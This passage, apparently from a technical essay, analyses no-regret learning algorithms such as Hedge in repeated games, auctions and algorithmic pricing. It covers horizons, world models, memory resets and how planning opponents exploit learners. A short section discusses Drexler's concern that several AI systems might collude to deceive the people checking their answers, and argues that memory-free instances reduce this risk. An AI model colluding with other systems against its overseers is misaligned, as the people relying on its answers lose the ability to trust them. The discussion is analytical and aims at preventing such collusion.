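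Arora, Dinitz and colleagues describe a different payoff rule. Repeating the same action for a third time pays ½, changing after two identical actions pays 1, and any move pays 0 when the previous two differed. As described, this rule has a loophole that tit-for-tat lacks. A player who repeats the pattern AABB earns an average of ½, as much as constant play, and has no external regret.

So if a learner provably has low external regret against every opponent, it will not keep cooperating with tit-for-tat. More generally, it can't keep accepting a fixed loss in most rounds for the sake of later reward. This rules out much long-term planning, but the learner can still sacrifice immediate reward for later reward in a small share of rounds. A learner that meets Hedge's best bound for two actions, for example, could cooperate in up to 294 of the 10,000 rounds. The learner can also use later effects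 to choose between actions with the same immediate reward. Hedge does neither, but a judge who knows only that an algorithm has low regret can't rule out either.

The conflict between the two regrets disappears when the opponent reacts slowly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the last few moves barely changes its probabilities, and they show that Hedge and Exp3 qualify. If both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both have low policy regret when it is measured by replacing only the learner's most recent moves. They can still do badly. Two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting and earning 0.2. Neither has much policy regret in this sense, because cooperating briefly would not have changed the other's behaviour.

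### Selection by developers

Even if a learner's updates ignore future payoffs, its developers may choose it for its long-term results. If they keep the algorithms that earn the most over many months, they may end up with learners that shape their opponents' behaviour.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a version of this objection. Their learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so defecting adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Its update uses only the present reward. Trained by itself, it almost always learned to defect. They then trained many such learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the update and the reward were the same as before.

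This selection copied what the learners had learned as well as their settings, so it could override their updates. A guarantee for the updates alone doesn't cover a system in which selection keeps overwriting the results. The guarantee still applies if developers only choose among no-regret learners and then let the chosen one run. In this game every cooperative move adds ½ to external regret, so such a learner must eventually defect nearly all the time.

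Krueger and colleagues also found that a myopic learner can cooperate without any selection. They ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no weight on future reward. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, and Q-learning wrongly credits those rewards to the present move. The Q-learners that kept cooperating have large external regret. Hedge avoids this error because it compares both actions against the same move by the opponent.

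Even when learners always reach the same long-run outcome, selecting among them can affect how they reach it. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose algorithms choose between a high and a low price. Each algorithm adjusts its probabilities in whatever direction raises current profit, and both always end at the low price. The firms, however, choose the learning rates to maximize discounted profit over the whole period. In one example, both algorithms start with a 90% chance of choosing the high price, and one firm's learning rate is 1. The other firm's best learning rate is about 0.91, although a faster rate would bring it to the currently more profitable low price sooner. Cutting prices more slowly gives the rival less reason to cut its own, so high prices last longer.

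This depends on the payoffs. In the example, undercutting a high-price rival gains 1, while matching a low-price rival gains 2. A slow learning rate can be worthwhile only when undercutting gains less than matching. With Liu and colleagues' payoffs, the corresponding gains are 0.4 and 0.2, and a faster learner always earns more. Selection for long-run profit would then favour the learner that defects soonest.

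Other studies suggest that competition among developers limits this kind of shaping. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated a million pairings of Q-learners with different learning rates, exploration rates and weights on future profit. When each designer chose settings to maximize its own profit, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Strong collusion required the designers to choose settings jointly. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that firms with different costs collude much less when they choose their strategies rationally. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that firms may abandon Q-learning if rivals can exploit it during training.

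High prices don't prove foresight. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes an equilibrium in which prices are high even though neither seller threatens to punish the other. One seller is a learner with low swap regret, and the other sets prices without reacting to the learner.

Developers can also deliberately build in the longer horizon. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) treat each episode of a game as a single move in a larger game. An outer learner chooses the strategy for the next episode, taking into account how the opponent will learn from it. In their experiments, the outer learner exploited simple learners almost as well as possible.

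The objection therefore succeeds for some complete systems, although Hedge's own update remains myopic. If people compare profits every few months and choose a new learning rate, the foresight belongs to the firm. If an automated process does this without human checks, it falls inside the boundary proposed earlier, and its horizon counts as the system's. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent selection from lengthening the horizon by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the later benefit of each action. This largely restored defection in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection had led to larger changes in users' interests.

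A judge can run the prisoner's dilemma diagnostic on the whole system for long enough to include several rounds of selection. If the system learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat but defects against an opponent who always cooperates, its behaviour depends on later consequences, whether or not its individual updates do.

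## What the learner must remember and model

A system that cooperates with tit-for-tat but defects against an opponent who never retaliates needs some information about how each opponent reacts. Hedge keeps only one score per action, whereas a planner needs a model of what each action leads to in each state. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a full table of these effects has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, while Hedge would store five scores.

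### How much memory low regret requires

A learner can sometimes do without a score for every action. Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, give an algorithm that tracks only a small, changing pool of actions. It regularly adds a few actions at random, and it drops an action if an older one in the pool has done nearly as well since the newer one joined. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows as $T^{4/5}$ with 10,000 actions and memory for about 100 numbers. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) reports that later work reached regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$ for $n$ actions, with even less memory.

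Peng and Zhang's algorithm relies on an opponent who fixes all the rewards in advance. They also prove that if the opponent can respond to the learner's past choices and random draws, average regret can approach zero only if memory grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. To guarantee low regret against such an opponent, the learner must therefore remember a good deal about how its actions have performed. It doesn't have to represent how the opponent behaves, since Hedge's scores are enough against every opponent.

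### When competence requires a world model

Some other kinds of competence do require a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can receive any goal from a large family. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach this state, then take this action, then reach that state", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$ if its chance of success on each one is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

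Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They prove that someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105.

In this method, a tester offers the agent a bet. Suppose the tester wants to know how likely an 8-cent bid is to turn a calm rival aggressive. The tester tells the agent to bid 8 against a calm rival 25 times. If the agent opens with a bid of 3, it succeeds only if the rival turns aggressive at most $k$ times. If it opens with 6, it succeeds only if this happens more than $k$ times. The opening bid is one sub-goal and each trial adds two, so the depth is 51.

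If the true probability is 0.5, "more than 11 times" comes true 65.5% of the time and "at most 11 times" 34.5%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 59% of the time, so it has to open with 6. When $k$ is 13, it likewise has to open with 3. As the tester raises $k$, the agent must therefore switch from 6 to 3 at 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. Either estimate is off by 0.02, well within the general bound of 0.105.

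Depth can compensate for a high failure rate. The error bound is the same, 0.105, for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 451. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For $P = 0.01$, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.021, which is twice the probability, so the agent might contain no information about such an event.

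Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in this case. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on the agent being reliable at every goal, although the environment was small.

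The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the agent uses the information to plan.

The theorem's limit on failure is called a "regret bound", which is easy to confuse with Hedge's guarantee. The theorem's bound is measured against the best multi-step strategy for each of many goals, while Hedge's is measured against a single fixed action. Hedge can meet its guarantee while failing nearly all of the tester's goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

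A long horizon isn't enough for the theorem to apply either. The learner that held each action for ten rounds learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat without modeling its opponent, because it had only one objective and could find a good action by trial. The agents in the theorem have to succeed at goals that combine the same facts about the environment in different ways, so they can rely much less on memorized answers.

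### The myopic exception

The error bound has $n-1$ in the denominator, so it gives no information when $n$ is 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better in this case. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must reach with its very next action, its choices don't narrow down any single transition probability, which could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent's only goal is to win the next auction, and it bids 8. This choice is right if a bid of 8 wins 90% of the time and a bid of 6 wins 60%, and it is still right if the figures are 20% and 10%. It is also right if every bid is equally likely to win, whatever that probability is. The observer therefore learns at most that no other bid is more likely to win. In the 25-trial bet, by contrast, the best choice depends on how often something will happen, so the agent needs the size of the probability.

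Hedge's scores contain some information about its rival. In the five-auction example at the start, the final scores for bids of 3, 6 and 8 were 14, 16 and 10, and a win with each bid earned 7, 4 and 2. Dividing each score by the earnings per win shows that the rival bid below 3 in two auctions, below 6 in four and below 8 in all five. This frequency table is enough to predict how often each bid will win if the rival keeps bidding the same way, but a planner would also need to know whether the rival raised its bids in response to the program's, which the table doesn't show.

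The exception means that a myopic system does not need a world model, but it may still have one. Drexler's translation system, for example, would know a great deal about the world but have a bounded task. Finding a world model in a system therefore shows that it has one of the things planning requires, but not that it plans.

### Chance, averages and hidden information

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomizes and always sees the full state of its environment. Most no-regret learners randomize, and few can see everything about their rivals. Two later papers relax both assumptions.

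*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent that chose its side of the tester's bet by tossing a coin would win half the time. Since no agent can do better than always winning, its failure rate would be at most one half, even though it knew nothing about the probability in question. In the worked case above, the bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem states.

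Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over many bets. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, and the agent chooses the worse side with probability $w$. Its shortfall, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the better side wins 75% of the time, an average shortfall of 5% means the agent picks the wrong side only 7.5% of the time. Close bets show little about what the agent has learned, because a wrong choice adds almost nothing to the shortfall. To keep the average low, the agent must therefore tell which side is better when the odds clearly favor one. A low average is also weaker evidence than a limit on failure that holds in every case. Part of Nayebi's error bound is proportional to the average shortfall, and greater depth doesn't reduce that part.

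When part of the environment is hidden, simple bets no longer reveal the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best side of every bet is the same but the odds differ. A tester can learn more by offering a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds. If the agent prefers the bet to a 60% lottery but prefers a 70% lottery to the bet, its choices imply a probability between 60% and 70%.

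Nayebi also proves a result about memory. If an agent's memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite choices, the agent must do badly after at least one of them. Hedge has this problem because its scores don't record order. Suppose that whichever of two actions succeeded in the last round will succeed again with probability 0.75. If the successful actions were A, A, B, the better choice is B, and if they were B, A, A, it is A. In both cases, Hedge gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, it chooses A with probability 0.62 and succeeds 44% of the time after the first sequence and 56% after the second. Its average is 50%, one third below the 75% it could achieve by remembering the last round. Any learner that stores only totals has the same average shortfall here, because a change that raises its success rate after one sequence lowers it equally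 after the other.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is placed in one of several environments without being told which. If two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that point with different memories in each. If the agent may fall short of the best possible performance by at most a tenth of the expected loss from acting wrongly there, the distributions of its memory states in the two environments must be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely distinguishable.

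Tit-for-tat and an opponent who always cooperates look the same until the learner defects. Once Hedge has defected, its memory distinguishes them, because an observer could work out from its two totals how often the opponent has defected. But Hedge goes on defecting against both, so memory that separates the cases isn't sufficient for planning, though it is necessary. Similarly, according to Yamin and colleagues, separate memories alone don't let anyone reconstruct a model of how the environment works. That becomes possible if the memory can also be used to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of one-step test goals.

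### Why a live opponent breaks the assumptions

Richens and colleagues' proof requires an environment that stays the same while the agent repeats its trials. A live opponent can violate each of the proof's main assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | How a live opponent can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | The environment has a limited number of states | A learning rival's scores can keep growing |
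| Stationary | The same action in the same state always has the same chances of each result | The rival changes how it responds |
| Every state reachable | The agent can always get back to try again | The rival holds a permanent grudge, or the platform bans the account |
| Fully observed | The agent sees the whole state | The rival's memory and budget are private |

Counting the rival's memory as part of the state could make the environment stationary again. But the agent can't see that memory, which may have no fixed size. Cifuentes and Nayebi allow for hidden information but assume finitely many states and unchanging rules. Yamin and colleagues allow several environments, each of which stays fixed while the agent is in it.

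None of these theorems proves that a system which performs well against learning rivals contains a model of them, though it may still contain one. Richens and colleagues expect the requirements to be stricter in realistic environments. One can check whether Hedge has such a model by reading its code. For an opaque system, success at many different multi-step goals is good evidence of a world model, but success at one repeated task is weak evidence.

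### Memory and collusion

Drexler's advice on memory comes from a discussion of how to get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems that nobody fully trusts. Several systems can propose answers while others criticize them, but they might collude to deceive people. Drexler says collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, when partial collusion is enough, when they make repeated decisions that all of them can observe, and when they all know these conditions hold. He recommends "fixed (hence memory-free)" instances, so that each decision is a single move by a system with no history.

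A no-regret learner departs from this recommendation by design, because it changes after every round and each round is much like the last. Other conditions on the list may hold too. If a platform supplies the same bidding program to a few large advertisers, the programs are few and similar. If it publishes the bids to help the programs learn faster, it also makes their actions observable.

Collusion doesn't require much memory. Tit-for-tat needs only one bit, the opponent's last move. Hartline notes that the Q-learning pricing programs in 2020 experiments by Calvano and colleagues remembered just one period. They still learned to charge high prices and to punish a rival that cut its price.

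Hedge's scores take up little space too. Over 10,000 auctions, the three scores in the bidding example can take about 170 billion combinations, which amounts to 37 bits, or fewer than five characters of ordinary text. How the program uses the scores matters more than their size. Under Hedge's update, the score for undercutting keeps rising relative to the score for the high price, as defection's did in the prisoner's dilemma. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a proof that learners converge to competitive prices when they play each other if, like Hedge, they nearly always choose an action with one of the best totals.

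But removing memory of rivals doesn't guarantee low prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds seemingly collusive behaviour among programs that don't take competitors' prices into account. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes a model in which each firm sets random prices for a while, estimates demand as if it had no competitors, and then charges what looks best, and prices can settle above the competitive level. Hartline reports a comparison of two versions of Q-learning with no memory of past play. Prices were competitive when the programs saw what every price would have earned, and higher when they saw only the results of their own prices. These programs made statistical mistakes and had no memory in which to store a threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* makes the same observation about earlier studies of learners with limited exploration.

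So for pricing, a few scores that a sound rule updates with full feedback seem safer than a memory-free program that estimates demand badly. This evidence covers only one kind of harm, whereas Drexler was concerned with deception by far more capable systems. Opponents can also exploit the scores, as the discussion of predictability explains. And a short list of scores can understate what the learner remembers if the actions themselves have memory. If Hedge chooses between "play tit-for-tat" and "always defect", it stores only two numbers, but tit-for-tat remembers the opponent's last move and threatens to punish defection. A learner whose memory is a set of neural network weights or pages of its own notes can carry far more from one round to the next, and no comparable proof covers how it will use that memory.

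### What a reset would cost

An advertiser could follow Drexler's advice part of the way by setting the scores back to zero at regular intervals. Suppose this happens every $M$ rounds. The best fixed action over the whole run can't have earned more than the best action of each block, added together. Total regret is therefore at most the sum of the blocks' regrets:

$$\frac{T}{M}\sqrt{\frac{M\ln k}{2}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{T}{M}}\,\cdot\,\sqrt{\frac{T\ln k}{2}}.$$

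Dividing the run into 10 blocks multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The table gives the per-round bound for 10 actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate tuned to the block length.

| Reset | Over 10,000 rounds | Over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Every 1,000 rounds | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Every 100 rounds | 0.107 | 0.107 |

If the program resets at a fixed interval, its guarantee stops improving, so it is no longer a no-regret learner. The nightly update considered earlier is different because it delays learning but keeps the record. An advertiser who resets every 1,000 auctions loses at most about 3% of the maximum reward per auction, compared with the best fixed bid. That loss may be acceptable if the advertiser wants to limit what the program can carry forward.

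Resetting can also increase earnings when the environment changes. In the earlier test with a refund on bids of 8, a program with 10,000 auctions of history took 10,000 more to switch. With a reset every 1,000 auctions and a learning rate of 0.05, it would be choosing the better bid 99% of the time within about 550 auctions, regardless of when the refund began.

Forgetting gradually can be much worse than forgetting everything at regular intervals. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) compares two learners that use at most the most recent tenth of a run's $T$ rounds. One restarts Hedge at the end of each tenth, and its regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The other applies Hedge to a sliding window, dropping the oldest round as each new one arrives, and in the worst case its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

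A repeating cycle of 900 rounds shows how this happens. Action A gives a reward of 1 per round for 300 rounds, B does so for the next 200, A does again for 100, and then neither gives any reward for 300. Consider a learner that nearly always picks the action with the most reward over the last 300 rounds. It earns about 300 in the first stage. In the second, it stays with A for 150 rounds before switching to B, so it earns only 50. In the third, each new reward from A replaces an old one from A in the window, so B keeps its lead and the learner earns nothing. The learner gets about 350 per cycle, 50 less than it would by always playing A, and this shortfall recurs in every cycle. A learner that restarts every 300 rounds earns close to 500.

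A reset limits memory only if it covers everything the program can read. A program that can read the public auction log can rebuild its scores in seconds. If a forecasting model supplies the rewards and someone keeps refitting it to past campaigns, the model preserves much of what the reset erased. Rivals also keep their own records, including of how the program behaves just after a reset.

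## How well the learner's behaviour can be predicted, and who gains from it

Drexler's proposal depends on people being able to predict what a service will do before they release it. Few learning systems are as predictable as Hedge. Anyone who knows its five-line algorithm and its learning rate can calculate how it will respond to any sequence of rewards. Rivals can do this too, and some can profit from it.

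### What a tester can know in advance

A tester knows Hedge's regret bound before the first round, but the bound doesn't reveal which action Hedge will favour in round 6,000.

A different property does. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call a learner "mean-based" if it rarely picks an action whose total reward so far is clearly behind another's. Let $S_t(i)$ be the total for action $i$ and $p_t(i)$ the probability of choosing it. Over $T$ rounds, a learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if

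$$S_t(i) < S_t(j) - \gamma T \quad\text{implies}\quad p_t(i) \le \gamma,$$

and it is mean-based if $\gamma$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge and common variants of Exp3 qualify. In the earlier example with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge has a $\gamma$ of about 0.011, so an action that is 106 points behind the leader has a chance of about 1% at most.

Hedge is even more predictable against a single opponent, because the opponent's own moves determine what each of Hedge's actions would have earned. An opponent who knows the learner's payoffs and learning rate can therefore compute Hedge's probabilities for any round without observing its actions, but can't predict which action Hedge will randomly draw.

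Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, point out that a no-regret guarantee describes past performance, while the mean-based property describes the next move. Neither implies the other. For example, the rule that always plays the current leader is mean-based, yet it earned nothing on the alternating rewards considered earlier. Durmann and Kleber also prove that, because bandit learners need to explore, their $\gamma$ can't shrink faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds.

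The property is useful for safety because it allows predictions about whole markets. Durmann and Kleber cite a theorem that if all players are mean-based, their play converges to the actions that survive repeated deletion of dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action or mixture of actions beats it whatever the rivals do. The theorem generalizes the earlier result on competitive prices, and in many pricing games a regulator could use it to rule out lasting high prices without running a simulation. However, it gives no explicit speed of convergence, and it does not apply if even one player plans ahead.

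### What an opponent gets by committing first

The usual benchmark for a planning opponent is the Stackelberg value. This is the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy, which may be a random mixture of actions, when the other player then plays the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma it is only 0.2, because the other player will defect against any commitment.

Deng and colleagues prove that a planning opponent can get at least about this value per round from any no-regret learner, if none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent repeats its commitment every round, so the learner faces an unchanging environment and settles on the best reply. Whether the opponent can get more depends on the learner and the game.

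| Learner and game | Can the opponent get more per round in the long run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner, if the two payoffs always have the same sum | No | The learner secures its own share of a fixed total |
| Any no-regret learner with two actions | No | With two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret |
| A learner with low swap regret, in any game | No | The learner does well on each set of rounds in which it played the same action |
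| A mean-based learner with three or more actions | Yes, in some games | Old rewards can hide the action that is now best |

A learner with two actions, A and B, could have replaced every B with A, replaced every A with B, or exchanged the two throughout. The regret for the exchange is the sum of the other two regrets, so it is small when both are small.

In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that when one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent's total reward can exceed the value of the game over the same rounds by at most the learner's regret. Against Hedge with ten actions and rewards between 0 and 1, this surplus is at most 107 points in 10,000 rounds. They also construct strategies that collect a surplus of this general size, partly by profiting while the learner is still discarding bad actions and partly by alternating moves faster than the learner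 can adjust.

### A game that the learner loses without regret

Deng and colleagues use a game with three actions to show how a mean-based learner can do much worse. Each cell below gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it can't achieve this by committing to a fixed mix of moves. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the opponent −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

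Against a mean-based learner, the opponent instead plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Over 10,000 rounds, this produces three phases.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner mostly plays | Opponent's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round | Final scores of Left, Mid and Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 500, −5,000, 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 | 0, −4,500, 0 |
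| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | −4,500, 0, 0 |

The learner loses its early winnings in the second phase, but it forgoes more in the third, where it earns 0 from Right in each of the 4,500 rounds when Mid would have earned 1. Mid's running total still includes the 5,000 points it would have lost in the first phase, so it only catches up with Right's as the game ends.

With a learning rate of 0.05, Hedge earns about −9 in total and the opponent about 8,660. Hedge's external regret is about 9, since no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. Its swap regret is far larger, because it would have earned about 4,350 more by playing Mid each time it played Right.

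The opponent's gain comes entirely from timing. If it alternated Top and Bottom, it would play each just as often but lose about 1 per round, because the learner would then split its play between Mid and Right. Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's task as steering, where the learner's scores are a position that shifts with each move and determines the learner's reply. A tester who has only watched the learner against opponents that don't steer it may never see behaviour that a planning opponent can bring out.

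### The auction that takes a bidder's full value

The earlier auction result of Braverman and colleagues, in which a bidder ends up with no net gain, works similarly. Suppose a seller offers one item in each of 12,000 rounds. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, and only the buyer knows its value in each round. The best fixed price brings in $3,000 in total.

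The seller instead lets the buyer either stay out or bid $1. A bid always wins, but the winner pays nothing in the first 6,000 rounds and $1 after that. The buyer uses a mean-based learner with separate scores for each value.

- **At a value of $1**, the buyer never pays more than the item is worth and bids throughout.
- **At 50 cents**, the buyer gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. The score for bidding stays positive until the last round, so the buyer keeps bidding.
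- **At 25 cents**, the buyer loses 75 cents each time in the second half. The score for bidding reaches zero at round 8,000, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns $2,000 between rounds 6,001 and 8,000, when every item sells, and another $2,000 in the last 4,000 rounds, when half the items sell. The total of $4,000 is a third more than the best fixed price would bring. Braverman and colleagues prove that, with more bidding options and carefully staggered prices, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full $6,000 that the items are worth to the buyer. The seller can fix the scheme in advance without knowing how likely each value is.

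The regret guarantee still limits a buyer's losses. A buyer can always stay out and earn zero, so a no-regret buyer can't end up far below zero. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) uses this argument to show that even a seller who knows several buyers' algorithms can't take much more than the full value of the goods to the buyers.

If the buyer refuses to bid above its value, the seller in this example can still earn $3,500 by another scheme. Rival bidders are less dangerous than the seller. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, prove that if a mean-based bidder's value is fixed and publicly known, a rival bidder gains no more than its Stackelberg value per round. The advertiser whose slot is always worth 10 cents fits this case. If the bidder's value is private and varies, the rival can do much better in some auctions.

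### Learners that resist

Hartline explains why a learner with low swap regret escapes the trap in the three-action game. The learner keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves from Left to Right, the record for Right starts almost empty, and Mid soon looks better. The learner switches to Mid, and the opponent starts losing 2 per round.

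Mansour, Mohri and colleagues show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) that this protection requires low swap regret. If an algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of rewards, they can construct a game in which an opponent gains $R/2$ more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it. Ignoring constants, the standard method's bound on swap regret for $N$ actions is $\sqrt{N}$ times the bound on external regret, or about three times with ten actions.

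The protection can also take many rounds to work. In an example of Hartline's, the opponent gets 1 if the learner plays Left and 0 if it plays Right, and the learner earns slightly more from Right. If the difference is 0.01, a learner with an average swap regret of 0.01 could play Left in every round. The opponent would then get 1 per round, although its Stackelberg value is 0.

Protecting a learner takes more computation when it has private information. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate low-swap-regret learner for each possible value isn't enough, and they propose a stronger form of regret that gives the needed protection. Their method for minimizing this regret has to consider every plan that assigns a bid to each value, and with ten bids and six values there are a million such plans.

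A learner can be predictable without being exploitable, although Durmann and Kleber attribute exploitability to predictability. An opponent who knows the code of a low-swap-regret learner can compute its next probabilities exactly and still gain no lasting advantage. An advertiser can therefore be safe without hiding its algorithm if it chooses one whose guarantee holds against an opponent who has read the code.

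### When being manipulable pays

Resisting manipulation isn't always in the learner's interest. In a modified version of the three-action game, the learner gets 3 extra points whenever the opponent plays Bottom, whatever the learner does, and the opponent gets 0.1 from Top and Left. The bonus doesn't affect Hedge's choices, since it raises all three actions' scores equally. Against a learner with low swap regret, the opponent's best plan is to play Top in every round, which gives each player 0.1 per round. Against Hedge, the earlier manipulation earns the opponent about 0.9 per round. Hedge earns about 1.5, because the opponent has to play Bottom half the time.

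Similar cases arise in more realistic settings. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies an employer who can change a worker's contract over time. It finds that both are sometimes better off if the worker uses a mean-based learner, though in other cases the worker is worse off.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare algorithms for a learner that doesn't know what its opponent wants. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. In some games, another algorithm dominates Hedge, but no algorithm dominates one with low swap regret. They also show that an opponent can reach the same set of long-run outcomes against any low-swap-regret algorithm. A tester can therefore predict what an opponent could achieve against such a learner without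 knowing which algorithm the learner uses.

Even so, no algorithm is best against every opponent. An advertiser who expects a generous opponent might deliberately choose a manipulable program. The program's behaviour would then serve the advertiser's long-term plan rather than a plan of its own.

### How hard it is to exploit a learner well

In a large game, an opponent may know the learner's code and still struggle to find the best way to exploit it. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, build games in which finding a near-optimal sequence of moves against Hedge would solve a version of the travelling salesman problem. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence in every game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The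 Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend the result to all mean-based learners and to opponents who may randomize. They also find that the problem is easy when one side's gain is the other's loss, because playing the best reply to the learner's current probabilities each round then comes within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total.

The hardness results offer a learner little protection, because they concern the best plan in specially built games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. In the three-action game, the opponent got far more than its Stackelberg value by switching only once, halfway through.

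A more practical obstacle is that an opponent may not know the learner's payoffs. An earlier result showed that finding a nearly optimal commitment against some mean-based learners may take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the opponent's number of actions. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with an accurate simulator of the learner, the number grows only polynomially in a large class of games. The simulator that a developer builds for safety testing would therefore also be valuable to a rival. Relying on an inaccurate simulator is risky, however, and the paper also proves that an opponent can't in general guarantee both a near-Stackelberg reward when its advice is accurate and low regret when it is wrong.

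### Does being exploitable count against agency?

Researchers describe the learner and its opponent very differently. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe an opponent with "strategic foresight" and a learner that reacts to past payoffs. Braverman and colleagues say that their buyers don't reason about how today's bids might affect the seller's decisions tomorrow. Both descriptions fit the earlier finding that Hedge has a horizon of one round.

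Lack of foresight only partly explains why a learner can be exploited, which weakens the argument that an exploitable learner isn't really an agent. The opponent profits from planning where the learner doesn't, but the learner could escape without planning. Hedge loses because its totals are out of date, which Mansour and colleagues call "the force of memory". In the last 4,500 rounds of the three-action game, Mid has a higher immediate payoff than Right. If Hedge reset its scores every 1,000 rounds, it would be playing Mid 99% of the time within about 100 rounds of the opponent's switch. Learners with low swap regret also resist exploitation without foresight, while a planner can be exploited if its model of its opponent is mistaken.

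The second step fails because people can be exploited too. They keep paying for subscriptions that began as free trials, and we still think they have goals. Hartline reports that a method which assumes low regret predicted people's behaviour in several experiments better than classical economic models did. Braverman and colleagues even defend their overpaying buyer, since it has no way to tell whether the high prices will last. A sensible person in that position might also keep bidding for a while.

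The program no longer resembles a person when the trick is repeated. Suppose the seller runs the same 12,000-round scheme again and the program keeps its scores. At a value of 25 cents, the score for bidding starts $1,500 below the score for staying out, and the free rounds raise it by only $750, so the program turns down free items throughout the first half. At 50 cents, the score for bidding starts at zero again, and the program overpays exactly as before. A person who had been through the scheme once would probably take the free items and stop at round 6,000. Giving the program the prices beforehand wouldn't help, because none of its five lines can use that information.

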